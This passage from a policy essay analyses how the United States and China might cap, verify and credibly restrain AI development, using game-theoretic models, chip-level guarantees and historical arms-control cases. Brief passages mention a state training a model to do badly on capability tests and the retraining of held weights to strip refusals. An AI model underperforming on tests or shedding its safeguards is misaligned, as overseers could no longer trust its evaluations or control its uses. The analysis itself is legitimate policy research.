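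Two optimistic governments could instead agree now on a freeze that begins in several years and holds both countries at whatever positions they have reached by then. Each could sign because it expected to be doing better when the freeze began, and both would avoid the risks of racing after that date. But both would have a strong reason to race until then, and the one whose expectation proved wrong would have reason to leave the agreement.

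## Whether compliance can be seen without exposing too much

A cap also fails if one side can cheat without the other noticing. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of shared disaster, suppose a cap gives the riser a share of 0.5. If the riser builds in secret and the leader never finds out, it collects 0.5 for one period and then has the power to claim 0.6, for a total of 0.59. If the leader finds out in time, the race restarts and the riser can expect 0.456. Complying is better for the riser only if the chance of detection is at least about 67 percent.

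This ignores the chance that a lone covert project would also end in disaster. If that chance were 10 percent, successful cheating would be worth only about 0.53, and a 41 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Above about 15 percent, the rising state would have no reason to cheat even if it were sure of not being caught. But the governments most tempted to cheat are probably those that think the danger is small.

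Better terms for the rising state also reduce the need for inspection. With a share of 0.55, it would comply if the chance of detection was at least 32 percent, and with a share of 0.6 it would gain nothing by cheating.

### What inspectors learn

A state can make cheating easier to detect by letting in more inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy can attack.

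In their model, one state can arm and the other watches it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in each period. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. The watching state can reward restraint with a better settlement, and can answer cheating by withdrawing the reward, attacking or arming in turn. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

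*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

*S* is what the two states together gain from the deal compared with punishment, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than under punishment. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. *λ* appears on the left because new weapons soon become known, and the reward then stops. The faster a state could arm and the more its weapons would matter, the higher *τ* has to be. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban because a few hidden warheads would change less under the limit.

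Inspectors increase *τ*, but they may also make an attack more effective. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a second condition. What the watching state would get by attacking a rival that has let inspectors in, plus what the rival would get by shutting them out and arming, must not exceed the total value of the deal. Otherwise no division of the benefits will satisfy both states.

In the running example, an attack would cost the leader 0.5 and leave it with 0.2, so it prefers a cap that gives it 0.5. But inspectors might learn where the riser's data centres get their power and how they are guarded. If that cut the cost of an attack below 0.2, the leader would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If the riser's share under the cap were 0.55, the leader would attack at any cost below 0.25. Giving the riser a larger share therefore makes the riser easier to trust, but it also means a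 smaller drop in the cost of an attack would lead the leader to break the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of its rival's violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Debs and Monteiro traced preventive war to uncertainty about whether a rival is arming. Coe and Vaynman add that a state could usually end this uncertainty by allowing inspection, so the uncertainty persists only where inspection would be dangerous. In an online appendix, they show that a state without a deal stays closed to inspection even when everyone knows it is arming, because secrecy would protect it in a conflict.

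### Palaces, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which guarded Saddam and had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

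Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened if Iraq could have shown its compliance without exposing too much. This is hard to establish because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and Debs and Monteiro doubt that any inspection could have proved it had none. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators searched the country thoroughly after the invasion, at modest cost. But they did so under a military occupation, which no government would accept as part of a treaty.

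Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked what they were making. The Allies had shown in Germany after 1919 that inspection was possible, but Britain refused it for fear of revealing what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned how weak British forces were, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

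The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, shows how better inspection methods can help. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites couldn't count them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, American negotiators proposed close inspection of a single Soviet factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other missile. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

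Those talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book argues that domestic changes such as leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control agreements possible. Domestic change can also end agreements, as it did with Japan's naval limits.

Coe and Vaynman also credit satellites for the success of SALT I after the 1964 missile freeze had failed. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by then, so these two cases can't show which change mattered more. The three settings they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is common. This figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the problem caused.

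Inspections under an AI cap would expose different things in each country. China might worry that inspectors would help the United States plan sabotage. American companies might worry that Chinese inspectors would copy their methods, which would narrow the American lead that a freeze was supposed to preserve.

### Why AI may be harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. In a 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" where two problems combine. Military and civilian uses look almost identical, so inspectors would need to examine a system closely to tell them apart. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that close inspection would expose many other secrets.

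Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one judging what an AI model was for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner planned to use it. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could pass for a cargo vessel.

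Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI. Members might have to put a cryptographic watermark in military systems, run them on distinct chips, or keep them on isolated networks. The cartel would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened silos and launched satellites from above ground. The difference made missiles easier to count, although neither government had intended this.

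Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Governments are large buyers of AI and could create a similar incentive by reserving military contracts for members.

The cartel would do little about a shift in power. Members could build as much military AI as they liked, provided they labelled it, and a state with a secret programme would leave off the label. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that their plan works only if a secret lead would be short and small, and if the first state to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. The leading and rising states have least to fear from each other under those conditions anyway.

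Coe and Vaynman's objection to inspection is strongest against a treaty that bans only military uses. A cap on large training runs would apply to every use, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide which were military. They mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make limits on mechanised armies easier to check, but nobody wanted to give up that much. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require the same kind of sacrifice.

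Even so, inspectors would have to check what the permitted data centres were doing. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, the kind of access that worries Coe and Vaynman. In the longer term, their draft would have the chips do part of the checking.

### Moving inspection into the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sets out the two main parts. A "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip would collect data on the chip's activity and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the chip and processor would protect them from physical tampering. If neither country trusted the other to make both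 the processor and the enclosure, different parties could make each one.

The chips could support an agreement in two ways. Under a verification agreement, they would produce proof of compliance, for example that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. The owner could still break the rules, but would then be unable to provide the proof. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden computations. If a state pretended to lose some chips and moved them to a secret data centre, chips built only for verification would run any computation there, unlike chips that enforce the rules themselves.

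Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think limits on model size, training data or total FLOP would be fairly easy to build in. Limits on what a model can do would be much harder, because a state could train its model to do badly on capability tests.

In 2025 this was only a proposal, and governments could not order it. Security modules for chips already existed, but companies had designed them to resist commercial threats, not attacks by a government that owned the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect the first versions to be improvised and don't think anyone could rely on the enclosure alone at first. Inspectors would have to keep a register of chips and check a random selection in person for tampering. Governments would also need to count the many AI chips already in use without such protection, and recall and refit some of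 them.

Each government might also suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design. One solution is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device lock if the processors disagree. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be bearable. But a design that lets another country switch off chips remotely replaces one weakness with another. If one side controlled such a switch, the other would be giving up control over whether its chips run, a much larger concession than sharing information.

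Factory checks could be quite strong. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a more than 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. But these checks would not find chips that a state altered later or made in an undeclared factory. For those, Aarne and Petrie rely on intelligence agencies, which could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images or notice when AI researchers suddenly changed their habits.

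### When breaking the agreement pays

To see whether such agreements would last, Aarne and Petrie model two equal powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, both race. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the winner gets *U* and the loser gets nothing. If *w* is the chance that the first to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting as long as

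*U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1.

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10 percent. The second estimate is based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. With those values, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to 56 percent.

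Under a verification agreement, Aarne and Petrie expect the first defector's chance to stay near 50 percent, because its rival would notice quickly and could respond with all its chips. They expect a higher chance under a ruleset agreement but give no figure. A state that found a way around the rules could use its chips freely while its rival's chips remained restricted, and a software flaw might free thousands of chips at once. A ruleset agreement could therefore be harder to break but more dangerous if broken. A verification agreement is also risky because both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race if it collapsed. Fear of that race might help keep the agreement in force.

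The model gives losing to a rival the same value as extinction. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74 percent limit would fall to 68 percent, because a government would have less to fear from a race. The model also assumes that the two states start out equal, but a leading state deciding whether to sign might already expect to win. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. But with the values they suggest, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state, so it would refuse unless the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent or its rival offered better terms.

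### Growth outside the cap

Even a perfectly verified compute cap would miss some growth, and better algorithms would probably be the largest source of it. Suppose both countries face the same FLOP limit on training a model, but American methods become three times as efficient each year and Chinese methods two and a half times. After five years, an American training run at the limit would be worth about two and a half Chinese ones.

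If the cap limited only the size of training runs, the leader would have an advantage in this kind of research, because it has more chips to run automated researchers on. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest also capping the total compute in data centres, which governments could check by tracking chips through the supply chain. China would lose less if American methods spread as quickly as they have in the past, but a treaty that restricted research would probably make companies publish less.

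Better algorithms would also make cheating harder to detect. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, a secret project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Aarne and Petrie answer that whoever has the most compute can use the same algorithms to stay ahead, so it's enough to control the most advanced models at any time. That works if an agreement lets the permitted developers keep advancing, but under a freeze they would have to stop, and a small secret project could eventually overtake them.

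Chip-making capacity is more likely to favour the rising state, because China is expanding from a much smaller base. The draft from Scher and colleagues would leave this capacity uncapped. If the American stock of chips doubled while the Chinese stock grew fivefold, a nine-to-one American advantage would shrink to less than four to one. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors visit chip factories, but they acknowledge that the technology could not stop a country with its own factories from making chips without the guarantees.

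A cap on training runs alone might therefore help the United States at first, while it has more chips for research, and China later, as its own factories catch up. Each would have a reason to leave the agreement while it was losing ground.

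## Whether the leader can promise not to exploit its position

Inspectors who can count a country's chips still can't know what its next government will do with them. If a cap preserved the American lead, China would have to trust the United States not to use its better models to dominate China, even if a later advance widened the lead.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make a promise not to exploit its position believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as deciding not to trample rivals even when AI would make it easy. This promise is narrower than a promise to keep compensating a rising state under a cap, because a restrained United States could still outcompete China or stop selling it chips. Patell and Guest study an American promise made without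 a cap, but a rising state deciding whether to sign a cap would also have to judge whether to believe the leader's promise.

They think it is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it could do so against a nuclear-armed rival. But a government that expected to be overpowered might attack first, even if that expectation was wrong.

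### Why the promise is hard to believe

A promise that would be very damaging for a country to break today may do it little harm to break later, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States now, but might hardly matter if AI had multiplied the size of its economy. America's past conduct is also weak evidence of whether it would keep such a promise, because other countries could push back at the time.

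Intentions can change too. Elections bring in new leaders, and officials who never sought dominance may start to want it once it is within reach. A change of president was enough to take the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after it was agreed. This is called the type shift problem, because standard models of signalling assume that each state has a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to dominate its rivals if it could.

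Patell and Guest give a simple condition for when a rival will tolerate this risk. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it becomes dominant, *c* the rival's cost of attacking now, and *V*<sub>B</sub> what it would lose by being trampled. The rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>.

In the running example, the riser has 0.3 and would lose 0.27 if the leader took everything from the next period onwards. If attacking would lose it 0.1 and end the danger, it holds back as long as *p* is below 37 percent. Suppose each new American president has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive. The risk over one term is well below that threshold, but the chance of at least one aggressive president over five terms is 41 percent, which is above it. This ignores the lower weight that the riser gives to distant losses. A promise that is good enough for a short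 cap could therefore be too weak for a permanent one.

### Four costly signals

A state can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action whose drawbacks would deter a bluffing state. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek and test them in a model. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't. The leader chooses a signal, and the rival then either attacks or lets the leader become dominant. An aggressive leader gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from exploiting its rival, while a restrained one gains nothing from doing so.

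**Tying hands** means creating a penalty for breaking one's own promise, usually by making the promise in public. An aggressive leader can easily make the same promise, since it loses nothing until it breaks its word. The promise can still work if the leader would lose at least *V*<sub>D</sub> by breaking it, because even an aggressive leader would then keep it. The rival would be safe, although it would learn nothing about what the leader wanted.

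It is hard to see where so large a penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and a dominant United States would have little to fear from foreign governments. It would still lose its good reputation, but Patell and Guest think that reputation, though of some value, is probably not worth enough to make it keep the promise.

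They find one case in which a public promise would reveal the leader's intentions. An aggressive leader might worry that if it left its advantage unused, its rival would build equally powerful AI. If it feared this more than an immediate war, and the penalty was larger than *V*<sub>D</sub> and *c* combined, it would refuse to make the promise, which would reveal that it was aggressive.

**Sunk costs** are paid up front, whatever the leader does later. For example, the United States could spend $50 billion on medical research with China. An aggressive leader would gladly do the same, because avoiding an attack gives it both peace and a chance to dominate, while a restrained leader gets only peace. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

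**Instalment costs** are spread over the future but equally unavoidable. Quek's example is a nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an instalment cost. An aggressive leader could also take on instalment costs, for the same reason. Years of payments to China would therefore be weak evidence of American intentions, since a government that planned to dominate would also keep paying until it was ready.

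**Reducible costs** are costs that a state pays at the start but can partly recover by acting as it said it would. In Quek's example, a government that threatens war builds bomb shelters, which repay part of their cost if war comes. Patell and Guest reverse this: the leader gets its money back by keeping the peace. An aggressive leader can imitate this signal too, but it would forfeit the repayment if it broke its promise. Unlike a public vow, the arrangement doesn't rely on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise.

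### Holding assets in escrow

The main proposal of this kind is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, it works only if the stake *m* is at least as large as the gain from dominance:

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

Suppose the leader in the running example has 0.7 and becomes able to take the riser's 0.3. It would need to stake at least 0.3, or 43 percent of its own share. If a cap had given the riser 0.5 instead, the leader would have to stake everything it had. More generous terms make a cap more attractive to the riser but also increase what a dominant leader could take back.

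These figures assume that a leader that broke its promise would certainly lose the stake, but a dominant United States might be able to seize it back. If it had an even chance, it would have to stake 0.6 rather than 0.3, and if its chance was above 57 percent, even staking its whole share would not be enough. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the riser. The United States would then have to strike the riser and the holder at the same time, which is harder.

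Growth could also make the stake too small. If AI made the total four times larger, the riser's share would be worth 1.2, and a stake still worth 0.3 would cover only a quarter of it. To avoid this, the stake could grow with the American economy or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, though it's hard to imagine a collection worth almost a third of the world's future benefits.

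The parties would also have to decide when the United States gets its assets back. If the date were fixed, an aggressive government could wait until the assets were returned and then attack. Patell and Guest's most practical answer is to use AI chips as the stake. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

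Parrack estimated that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. If so, it would have to keep eight-ninths of its computing power abroad for the loss of those chips to bring it down to China's level. Better algorithms would let the chips at home do more, so the share abroad would have to grow. And if American AI had already designed the weapons needed for dominance, losing the chips might come too late to matter.

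Alternatively, the holder could return the assets some years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability. That would give China time to catch up or negotiate, though it would not protect China permanently. Patell and Guest regard escrow as speculative. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Removing the option to dominate

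A leader could instead give up the means of dominating its rival. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The American promise in 1922 not to fortify Guam and the Philippines was a modest version. If such a guarantee were complete, neither of the two problems would matter, because a government that wanted to dominate its rival would be unable to do so.

The United States could promise that its AI models are unable to design a decisive weapon, or that they would refuse every request to design one, including requests from the US government. Nobody knows how to make a model refuse that reliably. Removing the ability is also difficult, because dangerous skills may emerge as a by-product of general improvement.

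China would also have to verify the guarantee, by confirming that the American models it had seen were safe and that there were no others in secret data centres. A model that passed inspection could still be changed afterwards, because anyone who holds its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Hardware-enabled guarantees might eventually help, but they would not show which scientific discoveries a state will turn into weapons.

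Dual-use inventions are a problem for every version of the guarantee. A model never used for weapons research could still discover a new material or manufacturing method that made the United States militarily dominant. To rule this out, developers would have to avoid using AI for much useful science, and the leader would lose much of what made its lead valuable.

A guarantee must also hold for the next generation of AI. Models already help to build their successors, so a harmless model could help to build a dangerous one. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each model refuses to work on a successor unless the successor has the same guarantee. This would be very hard to achieve. It could also be dangerous, because developers may need to change a model's goals to correct a mistake, and the same technique could lock in badly or maliciously chosen goals.

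Some guarantees would apply to weapons rather than AI models. "Active shields", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would need to identify an attack correctly even though both sides had reason to fool it. A missile that disables itself over Chinese territory is a simpler case, since it only has to detect its own location. But such limits would reassure China only if they covered most of the American arsenal, and they would weaken the American threat to retaliate.

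### Reassuring a doubtful rival

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very difficult to make a credible promise not to exploit its position if rivals were sure that it would become dominant and would want to trample them. It might still be possible with a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the likelier case, in which rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it and how it would behave.

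The running example shows how much this uncertainty helps. A riser that was certain on all three points would expect to lose 0.27, so it would attack if the cost of war were lower than that. If it thought each point had an even chance of being true, its expected loss would be only about 0.034. If American reassurance then cut the last probability to 25 percent, the loss would fall to 0.017. A promise can therefore prevent an attack without being fully convincing, as long as it keeps the riser's expected loss below the cost of war. It may also need to hold only until the rival catches up.

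For this easier case, Patell and Guest suggest steps that Washington could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more say over the use of force, so that a new president with different intentions would have more people to persuade.

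Such laws would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill to strengthen consultation with Congress defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. The rules on covert action also have gaps, since a president who cites extraordinary circumstances can limit notice to eight members of Congress. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were close.

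### Resilience as a substitute for trust

Two RAND proposals from 2026 rely less on the leader's promises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr calls for mutual restraint and assurance, with both governments formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for such commitments to solve the problem. More of his plan concerns resilience, including dispersing and protecting data centres, defending infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate after an attack. The United States would also watch China's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

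Mazarr's plan depends on AI power arriving gradually. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to reach some fields much later than others, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, a broken promise would usually do limited damage, and the injured side would have time to respond. In a sudden transition, the two countries would have to rely almost entirely on resilience.

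The "AGI Rideout" strategy relies even less on promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead and to keep future options open, not to win the race to AGI or slow it.

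Both strategies are meant mainly to protect the United States, but Chinese resilience would do more to make an American promise credible. Suppose the riser could keep 0.2 of its 0.3 even against a dominant leader. The leader would then gain only 0.1 by breaking its promise, so a stake of 0.1 would be enough to deter it from doing so. The riser's expected loss from being dominated would fall from 0.27 to 0.09, which would also reduce its motive to attack.

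A leader that wants to enforce a freeze by threatening to attack would dislike this result. Well-protected Chinese data centres would make American dominance less frightening, but they would make it harder to punish a breakout. Mazarr's pledge has a similar effect. If the United States promised never to attack Chinese AI projects, it would give up the threat that, on the sceptics' account, might have persuaded China to accept a freeze. The two governments could make an exception for proven violations of a cap, but they would have to agree on what counted as proof.

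### Whether reassurance concedes too much

An American critic could object that a leading country shouldn't concede anything to its rival without getting something in return. Patell and Guest answer that restraint is in America's own interest because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

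Their answer holds even for a leader that would like to dominate. Suppose the leader could expect 0.2 if the riser attacked, 0.7 by binding itself and keeping the peace, and 0.97 by waiting and then taking everything, if nobody attacked first. It should bind itself if doing so would prevent an attack that otherwise had more than about a 35 percent chance. For a leader with no wish to dominate, any reduction in the danger would be worth having, provided it gave up little by making the promise.

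The objection is much stronger against the measures most likely to convince China. If most American chips were kept abroad, the host countries could seize them, and barring AI from dual-use research would sacrifice medical and industrial progress. Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States is able to bind itself, rivals might press it for promises that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

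How much the United States can safely concede depends partly on what it needs its lead for. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" to mean a broader foreign policy with fewer military commitments. It argues that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, and that nuclear deterrence already protects the United States. On that view, the United States would lose little by giving up the ability to dominate China. People who think American primacy is valuable in itself, or essential to protecting Taiwan, will think it would lose much more.

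### What the riser could promise

The United States would want a promise in return. A China that caught up under a cap, or broke out of one, might use its new strength to demand better terms or to dominate. Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would apply to other countries. Some would be hard to apply to China, which has no competitive elections and no independent legislature to make a leader keep his word. China could still build respect for sovereignty into its models or place chips in escrow.

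But a riser has less to stake than the leader. In the running example, a riser that became dominant would gain the leader's 0.7, more than twice its own 0.3. Even if it only grew to 0.6 and demanded a matching share, it would gain 0.3, so it would have to stake everything it has. A riser can't post a large enough bond against its own future growth, so the leader would have to rely on limits that stop the growth. For China, accepting a cap on chips and training would be the nearest equivalent to an American foreclosure guarantee.

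Such an exchange would be uneven if the cap bound only China. China would give up its means of becoming stronger, which inspectors could partly check, while the United States would keep its strength and promise not to misuse it. If the cap stopped both countries well short of dominance, China would depend less on that promise, because it would mainly have to trust the United States not to break out of the cap.

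The promises the two governments have exchanged so far, such as the unwritten understanding on military AI that VOA reported, apply equally to both but require little of either. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. Neither measure includes verification or enforcement, or changes the balance of power.

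Even these may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If China expects to catch up, it needs an American promise to last only a few years, so a modest promise might be enough. But China would also have more to lose by promising to stop growing, which is the promise Washington would want most.
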